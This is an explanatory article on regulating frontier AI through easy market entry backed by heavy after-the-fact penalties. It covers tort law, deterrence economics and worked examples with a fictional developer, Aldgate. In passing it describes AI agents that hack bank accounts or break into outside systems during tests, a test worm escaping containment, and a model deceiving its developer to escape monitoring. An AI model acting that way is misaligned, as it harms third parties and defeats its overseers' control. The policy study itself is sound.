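# Lenient entry with severe punishment after the fact as a way to regulate frontier AI

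## What lenient entry with severe punishment means

Lenient entry with severe punishment is a way of regulating a risky technology. A firm may test and sell its product with few or no prior checks, but it faces heavy penalties if the product does harm or the firm breaks a rule. American law treats most household goods roughly like this. No official examines a new toaster before it goes on sale, but a maker whose toasters start fires can expect lawsuits and a recall. Prescription drugs, by contrast, need prior approval, so the maker must first persuade a regulator that the drug is safe and that it works.

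Lawyers and economists distinguish regulatory tools that apply before any harm (ex ante) from those that follow a harm or a breach (ex post). Ex ante assurance is the evidence of safety that a developer must give before it tests a model widely or releases it. An ex post sanction is a fine, an award of damages, a withdrawal order or a criminal penalty imposed afterwards. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) describes the trade-off between the two: some information about an activity's side effects arrives only once the activity has started, and by then undoing it is costly. Lenient entry produces this information early. The open question for AI is whether lenient entry can also cope with failures that are rare, catastrophic or hard to see, since much of its enforcement is incident-triggered, meaning that it starts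 only after a reportable event or a harm.

### Frontier AI and how it fails

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a small number of developers make, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A statute needs something easier to measure than capability, so California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, uses computing power. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability and is becoming rougher, and the threshold already misses part of the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the models the company released in 2026 stayed under it, including some that advanced the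 state of the art.

The failures at issue are misuse, accidents during testing, and autonomous misconduct by agents, which are AI systems that use software and the internet to carry out long tasks by themselves. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical for each. A criminal uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers ask a model to write a worm as a test, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages millions of computers. A user tells an agent to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The categories overlap in practice, as in the OpenAI breaches of 2026, when an agent broke into outside companies' systems during a test.

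### The tools

A licence is the strongest ex ante tool. A firm must hold one before it does some listed thing, such as training or releasing a model above a certain capability, and the regulator can refuse to grant it. A conformity assessment, used in European product law, checks a product against written standards before sale. Depending on the product, the maker does the check itself or pays an accredited outside body to do it. Required testing obliges the developer to run particular evaluations, for instance of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer with bad results may still release the model unless the law also lets the regulator block the release.

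The lawsuit is the oldest tool for regulating after the fact. Under negligence, a defendant owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts apply that test narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. A court would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used well-established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

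Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. American courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, where debris can land in the wrong place even when everyone does the job properly. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants advanced AI on that list, but concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical injury or property damage, and stolen data is neither. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges rarely add to the list and usually decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once the dangerous object has left its possession. Under either strict liability or negligence, a court may add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss meant to punish and deter, typically for reckless conduct.

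Regulators or courts can impose civil fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the worst cases. Regulators with withdrawal power can also order a product off the market or stop a test. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) point out in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that regulators usually need evidence of harm to fine a firm, whereas some can ban a product on suspicion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, may ban a medical device because of the risk it poses, before anyone has proved that it caused an illness or injury. When a technology's failures are hard to trace, the power to act on suspicion may matter more than the size of the fine.

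### One model under two regimes

Suppose a fictional company, Aldgate, has built a frontier model called Heron. Aldgate plans to test it in-house, then offer it to two hundred business customers, and finally sell it to everyone.

In the first stage, Aldgate's researchers want to find out whether Heron can write a worm. Under prior approval, they cannot begin until Aldgate has shown a regulator that the test environment will contain it. Aldgate has to explain what separates the environment from the internet, who reads the logs, and how quickly someone can shut it down. Aldgate has the burden of proof, so doubt counts against it. The regulator can refuse, or insist on a condition such as no live internet connection, before any harm is done. If the regulator is too strict, Aldgate loses months, and so do the people Heron would have helped, most of whom never know it. If the regulator is too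 lax, the worm escapes from an approved test and harms people outside Aldgate.

Under lenient entry, the researchers start on Monday and Aldgate doesn't have to prove anything to anyone. If the worm escapes, the owners of the infected machines bear the loss first. To recover it, they must notice the infection, trace it to Aldgate and, under negligence but not strict liability, show that a reasonably careful laboratory would have closed the gap. The state can act only once somebody finds out, which can take a while even for the company responsible. Porcaro recounts from press reports that OpenAI needed nearly a week to realise that it was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the worm instead infects two idle machines and dies out, that is a near miss, an event that did little harm but came from a fault that could have done great harm. Nobody has a loss worth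 suing over, a regulator that waits for harm has no reason to investigate, and the gap in the containment is still there for the next test.

The next stage is limited release. Under prior approval, Aldgate submits its test results, and the regulator permits a six-month trial with up to two hundred customers, requiring Aldgate to report anything odd. If the regulator also relaxes some of its ordinary rules for the trial, the arrangement is a regulatory sandbox. One customer then tells Heron to make money, and Heron breaks into bank accounts. The terms of the permission let the regulator suspend the trial that afternoon, without waiting for a court to decide whose fault the theft was.

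Under lenient entry, the account holders must at first pursue any claim themselves, and they may never learn that AI played a part, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe of stolen bank logins. If they do find out, they face a customer who gave an innocent instruction and a developer who did not foresee the result. Weil, discussing a similar case under Rhode Island law, notes that the victims would have to prove that the developer skipped a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, and there may be no such precaution. The loss then stays with them, while strict liability would move it to Aldgate. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that, in general, developers pay first for checks before release and usually pass the cost on to consumers, but victims pay first for harm and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.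 People who cannot afford lawyers, or whose individual losses are small, may get nothing.

Under prior approval, Aldgate must show that Heron's safeguards against criminals are good enough before general release. The regulator now has six months of evidence from two hundred customers, which helps but cannot show what millions of users will try. Under lenient entry, Aldgate releases Heron when it chooses. Some weeks later, a criminal gets Heron to write a worm and then vanishes, so the victims sue Aldgate. The outcome depends heavily on where they sue. Some American courts would let a jury decide whether Aldgate took enough care against a foreseeable misuse. Others have shielded manufacturers, including gun makers, even where the misuse was foreseeable. If a statute gives it the power, the state can fine Aldgate or order Heron off the market. The order works as long as Heron runs only on computers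 that Aldgate controls. If Aldgate had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Mixtures and degrees

Almost no real regime matches either version of Heron's story. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares several industries. Medicines go through strict trials, taking an average of twelve years from pre-clinical work to FDA approval, and lawsuits play a small part afterwards. Aircraft makers face lighter certification and a serious threat of liability. Regulators authorised the Boeing 737 MAX after less than two years of tests, then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. For ordinary products, liability is the main form of control.

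In their model, "lenient" and "severe" have exact meanings. Let *q* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that a product does society more good than harm. The approval standard *S* is the value *q* must reach before the product may enter the market, and the withdrawal standard *z* is the value at which it must leave. The liability rate *L* is what the firm pays for each unit of time that a bad product stays on sale, so its income falls from *v* to *v* − *L*. With no regulation, the firm enters at once and never leaves. *S*, *z* and *L* can each be adjusted by degrees. Lenient entry means a low *S*, and severe punishment means a high *L*, or a high *z* with a regulator willing to enforce it.

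The best settings in the model do not combine easy entry (a low *S*) with heavy punishment (a high *L*). When a good product would benefit society far more than it enriches its maker, as a vaccine does in a pandemic, the regulator should lower both standards and drop liability, because firms would otherwise experiment too little. When that extra benefit is small, the regulator should keep both standards at the levels that are best for society and use liability to discourage too much experimenting. These results may not carry over to AI, because harm in the model accumulates steadily while a bad product is on sale, so no single day can be ruinous.

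California's SB 53 has lenient entry but not severe punishment. Aldgate could release Heron without anyone's approval, but it would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release. If its yearly revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks of using Heron internally. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that the law penalises a failure to report but creates no new liability for the harm itself. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Three of the four kinds require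 an injury, a death or a catastrophe that has already happened, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Europe has been changing liability after the fact. Its strict product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*), but a separate proposal on AI liability has been dropped. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes an ongoing debate over who is responsible for harm a model causes during Heron's first stage, when it is being tested and is not yet on the market.

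### Why people favour the regime, and why others reject it

The oldest argument for waiting until harm occurs is that firms may understand their own risks better than officials do. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, made this one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation, reasoning that where firms know more, it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. AI companies know much more about their risks than officials do, and rules on AI go out of date quickly. A court can judge each case by the state of the art at the time, while a regulator would have to keep rewriting its standards. Weil thinks expert disagreement also favors liability, because a legislature must settle how dangerous AI is before it can write sensible prior checks, but a court only has to establish what happened to the plaintiff.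 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argues that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, also wants AI companies to be liable but sees no reason why that should rule out regulation, since aviation has both.

People who reject this regime for frontier AI argue first that some harms can't be undone. Curl and Rozenshtein make this argument about physical injury and elections, and add that an attack on critical infrastructure may be over before any remedy can begin. In the economic model of Figueroa and colleagues, the regulator may act only after a product is on sale, and the product is assumed for simplicity to do no harm during the investigation. A computer worm would do harm during that time.

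The other objection is that a firm may be unable to pay. Shavell's list also includes this possibility, along with the chance that an injurer escapes suit, which lowers the sanction probability (the chance that somebody discovers a harmful act, traces it to the firm and punishes it). A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause is judgment-proof, and the law under-deters it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is a useful supplement to regulation, but that this problem limits what it can do about catastrophes. If Aldgate is worth fifty billion dollars, it has as much to lose from a disaster that costs fifty billion as from one that costs five trillion.

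## How large and how certain a penalty must be

A firm deciding whether to pay for a safety measure compares the measure's cost with the penalties it would avoid. If every harmful act were punished, a penalty equal to the harm would be enough, because the firm would weigh other people's losses as if they were its own. Some acts go unpunished, though, so the firm discounts the penalty. To correct for this, economists set the penalty *f* at *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm and *p* is the probability that a harmful act is punished. The firm's average penalty per harmful act, *p* × *f*, then equals the harm. If one act in four is punished, the penalty should be four times the harm.

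Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, derive the rule by comparing two tests. A person commits a harmful act if the gain from it, such as the money saved by skipping a precaution, exceeds *p* × *f*. Society is better off if people commit the act only when the gain exceeds *h*. The two tests agree when *p* × *f* = *h*. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a version of the rule in 1789, and Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first printed in 1968) brought it into modern economics.

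### A worked case

Suppose Aldgate, the fictional developer, runs a 2% risk each year of an accident that would cost other people $50 billion. A better containment system would cut the risk to 1% and cost $300 million a year. It would reduce the expected harm by 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, so it is worth buying.

Now suppose the sanction probability is 40% and the penalty equals the harm. The system saves Aldgate 1% × 40% × $50 billion, or $200 million a year in expected penalties. That is less than the system costs, so Aldgate doesn't buy it. Under the formula, the penalty should be $50 billion ÷ 0.4, or $125 billion. That raises the saving to the full $500 million, and Aldgate buys the system.

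| Sanction probability | Aldgate's yearly saving if the penalty is $50 billion | Penalty that raises the saving to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | $50 billion |
| 60% | $300 million | $83 billion |
| 40% | $200 million | $125 billion |
| 10% | $50 million | $500 billion |
| 1% | $5 million | $5 trillion |

If the chance of punishment is 40%, any penalty above $75 billion would persuade Aldgate to buy this system. But the state rarely knows what a precaution costs. It doesn't need to know if the penalty is $125 billion, because Aldgate will then buy every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents and reject the rest. A $200 billion penalty would lead Aldgate to spend up to $800 million a year on a precaution worth $500 million.

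These sums assume strict liability. Under the textbook version of negligence in Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a company that took reasonable care isn't liable, so buying the system would free Aldgate from liability for the entire 2% risk. That would save it 2% × 40% × $50 billion, or $400 million, and it would buy the system even without a larger penalty. This works only if the court knows that reasonable care included the system. If the victims must also prove that the system would have prevented their accident, Aldgate escapes liability for about half the accidents even without the system, and the saving drops back to $200 million. Negligence also gives Aldgate too little reason to run fewer dangerous tests, because it pays nothing for the remaining 1% risk if it has been careful.

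Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, if the aim is deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Under the formula, a company whose accident was impossible to miss would owe only compensation for the harm, however recklessly it had behaved.

A court applying the formula has to estimate *p*, and the simplest estimate is an average for all firms. *Deterrence and Damages*, a law review article, warns that the chance of punishment usually falls as a firm's behaviour improves, so using an average deters differently from estimating *p* for each case. Suppose the containment system also cuts Aldgate's chance of being punished from 40% to 30%, because investigators would find fewer obvious faults. If the court estimates *p* for each case, the system still saves Aldgate $500 million a year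 in expected penalties. If the court uses an average of 35%, the penalty is $143 billion with or without the system, and the expected saving rises to $714 million, so Aldgate may overspend on the system.

### Late penalties and cheap enforcement

A penalty also weakens with delay. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, observes that people always gain by putting off a fine, whereas someone facing prison may want to get it over with. Suppose Aldgate discounts future money at 10% a year. If the $125 billion penalty arrives five years after the accident, Aldgate values it at about $78 billion. The containment system then saves $310 million a year, just enough for Aldgate to buy it. If the penalty takes ten years, its value falls to $48 billion and the saving falls to $193 million, so Aldgate skips the system. A court could make up for ten years' delay by adding interest at the same 10%, raising the bill to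 $324 billion. A young company whose investors expect high returns may discount more steeply. At 20% a year, a five-year delay cancels the whole increase in the penalty from $50 billion to $125 billion.

The formula also seems to let governments save money. It makes deterrence depend only on the product *p* × *f*, so a state could halve the chance of catching offenders, double the penalty and keep deterrence the same with fewer investigators. Polinsky and Shavell, building on Becker, show that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the best policy combines a low chance of detection with the largest fine the offender can pay. They add that the state should tolerate some underdeterrence, because preventing the least harmful offences costs more than it is worth. Lenient entry with severe punishment resembles this policy because it relies on few officials and the threat of a large penalty.

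In practice *p* may fall as *f* rises. Juries may be less willing to convict when the punishment is very heavy, and offenders may work harder to avoid detection. A firm also can't pay more than it is worth, so if Aldgate were worth only $50 billion, a $125 billion penalty would deter it no more than a $50 billion one. Becker noticed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish criminals severely and catch few of them. He suspected the cause was steady political pressure to hold down spending on police.

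### Liability and regulation together

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability and regulation considers four factors. Liability has the advantage on two of them, because firms know their own risks better than regulators do and because administrative costs are lower when nobody needs a court case until harm occurs, while a regulator has to check safe firms as well as dangerous ones. The other two factors favour regulation, since firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may escape suit.

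That advantage is probably small for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to supervise. Lawsuits are also expensive once they start. According to *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, a primer on the American system, victims who file claims receive about 46 cents of each dollar the system directly spends, and the rest goes to lawyers and insurance expenses.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) formalizes most of this argument but leaves out administrative cost. In the model, firms spend money on care to make accidents less likely, and an accident would do more harm at some firms than at others. Each firm knows how much harm its own accident would do, but the regulator knows only the range, so it has to set one standard for all. Acting alone, the regulator does best to require the level of care that suits a firm of average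 risk. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous too little.

Under liability alone, each firm chooses the level of care that minimises this sum:

cost of care + (chance of accident × chance of suit × harm or assets, whichever is smaller)

Under liability, more dangerous firms take more care, at least until the harm they could cause exceeds their assets. But they still take too little care unless they are certain to be sued and their assets cover the harm.

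Combining regulation with liability is generally best. The regulator sets a lower standard than it would without liability. The standard brings low-risk firms up to a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit leads more dangerous firms to exceed it. Liability alone is enough only if a suit is certain and every firm can pay in full. If lawsuits are unlikely or firms have few assets, the threat leads no firm to exceed the standard, and regulation alone works as well as the combination.

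Shavell's numerical example shows how quickly liability can stop helping. An accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and a regulator acting alone would require every firm to spend about $86 on care. Adding liability lowers the best standard to $70 if firms have $80,000 in assets and are sued 90% of the time, and to $76 if they have $70,000 and are sued 65% of the time. If they have $60,000 and are sued 50% of the time, the best standard is back at $86 and liability adds nothing, even though the firms could pay in full for more than half of the possible accidents.

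In an extended version of the model, the regulator knows about part of the risk and the firms have to guess. If firms badly underestimate the danger, regulation alone is again best, because they don't guard against a risk they haven't recognised. *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* gives the example of companies that made or used asbestos before anyone had identified its health risks. They expected no lawsuits, so they had no specific reason to take precautions. AI developers may be in a similar position with some kinds of failure, but the model's conclusion follows only if the regulator knows more than they do.

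### Severity and certainty in practice

In the formula, doubling the penalty deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of punishment. Research on crime suggests that it usually deters less. Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters more than the severity of what follows, and rests this partly on five studies of imprisonment:

- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines. The imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay.
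- Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which imposes very long sentences for a third serious offence. People with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests than similar people who had stood trial for a second strike but received a lesser conviction. The cost of the extra prison years probably far exceeded the benefit.
- Raphael and Ludwig compared gun homicides in Richmond, Virginia, with those in similar cities after federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes there. They found no apparent effect.
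- Lee and McCrary looked in Florida records for a sudden drop in offending at 18, when adult courts take over and punishment becomes harsher and more certain. The drop was tiny and statistically insignificant.
- Hjalmarsson used survey data on the same change. Young men did think that jail for car theft had become more likely, by about five percentage points on average, but there was no convincing change in the offences they reported committing.

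Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter, but lengthening an already long one adds little. The last two studies don't count against his claim about certainty, because they concern the chance of jail and his claim concerns the chance of getting caught, which can damage people's reputations or lose them their jobs whatever sentence follows. *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013), an earlier review for economists, reports that studies of police presence consistently find deterrent effects. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler 2024) likewise concludes that deterrence often works and gives most weight to the certainty that people perceive. A high probability of punishment would therefore do little to deter developers who don't believe in it.

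This may not carry over to companies. Becker showed that if offenders respond more to certainty than to severity, his model implies that they like taking risks. A cautious board might respond more to the size of a penalty, and a company, unlike a teenage car thief, can pay lawyers to work out its exposure.

Direct evidence on whether penalties deter companies is limited. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies of laws, punishments and regulation and calculated 25 average effects from them. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Punishment on its own had no consistent effect on either companies or individuals. At company level, ten studies gave an average correlation of 0.08 between punishment and compliance, which could be due to chance. Combinations of measures had a slightly higher and statistically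 significant correlation of 0.11 across six studies, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be smaller.

Studies conflict on whether regulatory policy, which includes inspections, reduces offending by companies. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large and significant reduction, while eighteen that measured correlations found a slight increase that could be due to chance. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up covering 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only single strategy with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that the result varied with the type of study.

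The evidence that punitive damages deter harm is also weak. According to *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability*, the best available study found no sign that the 46 American states that allow them have fewer environmental or safety torts than the four that don't, though poor data may explain this. Comparing states may also miss the effect on a large company that sells one product nationwide, since it would probably design that product with the strictest states in mind.

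Nearly half of the effects Simpson and colleagues collected concerned environmental offences, and another 30% financial ones. Such offences are common enough for researchers to count and compare across many firms. Too few studies reported company size or profits to test whether large firms respond differently. So regulators can't use this research to predict how a few very large AI developers would react to the threat of one enormous penalty for an accident that may never happen.

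Still, it gives some reason to raise *p* before raising *f*, and for frontier AI that may be affordable. In Aldgate's case, a penalty equal to the harm is enough once the sanction probability passes 60%. The containment system prevents $500 million of expected harm a year at a cost of $300 million, a net gain of $200 million. Society would therefore still come out ahead if a government raised the probability from 40% to just over 60% by spending less than $200 million a year on inspecting and investigating Aldgate alone. Becker's argument for saving on enforcement makes more sense for a police force watching millions of people than for a regulator watching a few companies.

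## What is learned by letting a technology in early

The penalty calculations assumed that everyone knew the risk. Aldgate had a 2% chance of an accident each year, and the only problem was to make Aldgate care about it. Nobody knows the risk of a new technology, and the strongest economic argument for lenient entry is that use reveals what tests miss. Testers look for failures they have thought of, on a limited budget, while a much larger number of customers bring tasks that no tester planned for. A regulator may therefore learn more from a year on the market than from another year of laboratory testing, and the public has the product in the meantime.

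### What one month of use teaches

Suppose Aldgate sells a customer-service agent that runs on its model Heron. A good agent has an incident, such as a leak of customers' data, in 2% of months, and a bad one does in 20%. The regulator starts out 80% confident that Aldgate's agent is good.

If an incident happens, the regulator's confidence that the agent is good falls from 80% to about 29%. The chance that the agent was good and had an incident is 80% × 2%, or 1.6%, and the chance that it was bad and had one is 20% × 20%, or 4%, so the new confidence is 1.6 ÷ (1.6 + 4). After a month without an incident, the same calculation gives 78.4 ÷ (78.4 + 16), or about 83%.

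One incident outweighs many clean months. It divides the odds that the agent is good by ten, while a clean month multiplies them by only 1.225, so Aldgate would need twelve clean months to get back to 80%. A year on sale without an incident would raise the regulator's confidence from 80% to about 98%. The regulator learns this quickly only because bad agents fail often. A clean year would be much weaker evidence if even a bad product rarely failed.

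### When to release and when to withdraw

In the model of Henry and colleagues, the belief *q* that a product is good rises and falls with such evidence. They start with an ideal planner who counts everyone's gains and losses. Before release, the planner stops paying for tests and abandons the product if *q* falls to a cutoff *s*, which is lower than both the approval standard *S* and the withdrawal standard *z*. After release, using the product produces evidence for free, but a bad product does harm for as long as it is on sale.

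The withdrawal standard can be surprisingly low. Suppose a good agent brings society $10 million a month and a bad one costs it $20 million. Society breaks even when *q*, the probability that the agent is good, is two-thirds. At 29%, it loses about $11 million in an average month, but withdrawing the agent immediately would still be a mistake. If the planner leaves it on sale until the next incident, a good agent will last 50 months on average and bring in $500 million, while a bad one will last five months and cost $100 million. At 29%, the expected value of waiting is about $71 million, or $27 million if the planner discounts the future at 1% a month.

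The same calculation favours early release. If tests were very slow or expensive, the planner would do best to release the agent at any belief above *z*, even if it expected to lose money at first. The risk is worth taking because incidents expose a bad agent within months, the harm before then is modest, and the planner can take the agent off the market. It would not be worth taking if a bad agent's next incident could cost $5 billion.

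### How the rules change a firm's choices

Left alone, Aldgate would not behave like the planner. Henry and colleagues assume that customers cannot interpret the technical evidence, so a firm earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, say $4 million a month for Aldgate. Tests cost money and could only delay or cancel that income, so Aldgate skips them and releases the agent at once. Bad news doesn't reduce the income either, so Aldgate never withdraws the agent.

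Suppose Aldgate faces a liability charge of $12 million a month for a bad agent, which in the model is an average that allows for the chance that the firm escapes paying. Aldgate would then lose $8 million a month on a bad agent and earn $4 million on a good one. Both figures are 40% of society's loss or gain, so Aldgate would withdraw the agent exactly when the planner would. But it would still test too little, because it pays the whole cost of testing and gets only 40% of the benefit. A test that costs $5 million and is worth $10 million to society is worth only $4 million to Aldgate. It therefore gives up too early on doubtful products and releases promising ones too soon.

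A charge of $24 million would make Aldgate bear society's entire loss from a bad agent, but Aldgate receives only 40% of the gain from a good one. It would therefore release good products too late, withdraw them too early and abandon too many in testing. The best charge is between $4 million and $24 million, which is less than the harm. The rule that a penalty should equal *h*/*p* gives a higher figure because it leaves out benefits that the firm cannot collect.

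There is some evidence that liability discourages innovation. Galasso and Luo, whom Gans (2024) cites in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after the threat of liability in that market grew. Earlier studies, including some of their own, did not find this effect.

A regulator with withdrawal power can order the agent off the market at *z* without charging Aldgate anything. The agent is then worth more to Aldgate than under a liability charge that leads to the same exit, so Aldgate tests for longer before giving up. Aldgate may release the agent sooner, to collect the extra income, or later, to gather more good evidence and start well above *z*, which would delay any withdrawal order.

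The regulator's power to order a withdrawal matters more when harm comes as a single event. In a version of the model where the firm makes one fixed payment after an incident, the payment gives it no reason to withdraw the product, so the regulator has to order it. AI accidents are often closer to single events than to a steady monthly loss.

Under authorization, the regulator sets both *S* and *z*, and the firm decides only when to give up testing, which depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. A firm that collects nearly all the benefit of a good product and bears none of the harm of a bad one tests products with poor prospects for too long. Liability helps by making the firm give up sooner.

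If most of the benefit goes to other people, the firm gives up on products that are worth testing. Liability would make that worse, whereas lower standards encourage testing by making success more likely and more lasting. Lowering the standards slightly does society little harm, because standards close to the best one do almost as well, while the additional testing is a substantial gain. Leniency helps in this case because it indirectly rewards the firm for research whose benefits it can't collect. A subsidy would also encourage this testing, without lowering the standards, if the state could finance it and judge which products deserved it.

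A general-purpose AI model probably benefits its users far more than its maker, so this result seems to favour lenient entry for frontier AI, but without heavy penalties and only if a regulator can still enforce *z*.

### Why a firm may not look for harm

Someone also has to look for the harm. In the model of Figueroa and colleagues, a firm divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating what harm the product might do, and whatever it finds becomes public. More investigation lowers the chance of finishing. If the firm finds nothing, the regulator can investigate after the launch.

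Figueroa and colleagues then work out which rules would make the regulator act efficiently at that stage. Their regulator cares about consumers but ignores the firm's profit, which distorts its decisions. Suppose the expected harm exceeds the product's total value, so a ban is sensible unless an investigation shows the harm to be small. Investigating might save a good product, but a regulator that ignores profit undervalues saving it. Fines go to consumers in the model, so a maximal fine, which takes the firm's entire profit, gives the regulator the right incentive to investigate.

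Such rules remove the firm's reason to look for harm before release. When the expected harm is moderate or small, the product stays on sale as long as nobody knows how harmful it is, so a discovery can only bring a fine or a ban. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone has shown that the harm is tolerable, and even then the maximal fine takes all the profit. In both cases the firm gains nothing from investigating, and doing so makes it less likely to finish the product.

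To get the firm to look for harm, the regulator has to leave it some profit. In one set of examples, the product is worth 2 to society, half of it profit. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best compromise lets the regulator ban the product on suspicion but limits expected fines to 0.56, and the firm spends 38% of its resources on looking for harm. When the expected harm is 2.46, expected fines fall to 0.42 and the firm spends 46%. When the expected harm is 1.49 or less, it is better not to try to get the firm to look, because the necessary rules would distort the regulator's decisions too much. The firm looks in order to avoid a ban, so the arrangement is closer to prior approval than to punishment after the fact.

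Competition further reduces each firm's effort to investigate harm. In a numerical example where a monopolist would spend 47.5% of its resources on investigation, two rivals spend nothing on it if competitive effort almost entirely determines who wins the market. If luck plays a large part, each spends about 31%, and together they have a 52% chance of discovering the harm, slightly higher than the monopolist's.

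These results concern products that their makers cannot easily change, such as asbestos. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability can reduce its future penalties by retraining the AI or adding safeguards. The theoretical model omits this reason to look for dangers. The reason is weaker if the repair is expensive, or if the investigation would leave a record that plaintiffs could use to prove recklessness.

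### Limited release

Penalties also deter less when a developer underestimates the risk. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that a charge equal to the harm leads a developer to make the right decisions about testing and release if it agrees with society about the risk. A more optimistic developer expects to pay less. Suppose Aldgate estimates its accident risk at a tenth of the true figure. Even if punishment is certain, it expects a containment system that prevents $500 million of expected harm a year to save it only $50 million, so it won't pay $300 million for the system. A developer that is sure no harm will happen ignores the penalty altogether.

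A tax on expected harm, paid in advance, could correct for this if the regulator knew what each developer believed. But developers who had to report their beliefs would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by controlling the number of users. If uncertainty is low, it allows full release. If uncertainty is high, it caps the number for a trial period, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. This policy gives the best outcome whatever the developer believes, and it still works if the developer could not pay for all the harm. Financial regulators' sandboxes work similarly.

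The size of the trial depends on how fast evidence accumulates. In the model, the chance that a trial produces useful information is (*n*/*κ*)^*α*, where *n* is the number of users, *κ* is the number that would guarantee it, and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is a million and *α* is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10% chance and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first users add the most to this chance, so a small trial is informative relative to the harm it risks. This curve is an assumption, and it suits common failures better than rare ones.

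Developers sometimes run such trials without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026. But in the paper's model, a developer left to itself admits more users to the trial than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm to other people. It may also skip the trial entirely.

### When nobody can undo the release

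A trial is useful only if the regulator can act on the result. Ottaviani and Wickelgren concentrate on the cost of undoing an activity. Suppose a two-year project is equally likely to benefit society by 10 a year or to harm it by 12, and the regulator can find out which only by letting it run for the first year. The project loses 1 a year on average, so the regulator should block it if it can't learn from the first year. If the regulator can stop the project at no cost, it should allow it. The expected loss is 1 in the first year, and the expected gain is 5 in the second, because the project continues only if it is good. This leaves a net gain of 4. If stopping the project costs *k*, the expected gain falls by *k*/2, because the regulator stops it half the time. The project is then worth allowing only when *k* is below 8.

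A firm can affect how hard its activity is to undo. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that Facebook began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying the company, which makes a later break-up more expensive. In their model, a firm that can choose this difficulty sets it higher than is best for society. An AI developer might do the same without meaning to, by encouraging customers to build their systems around its model.

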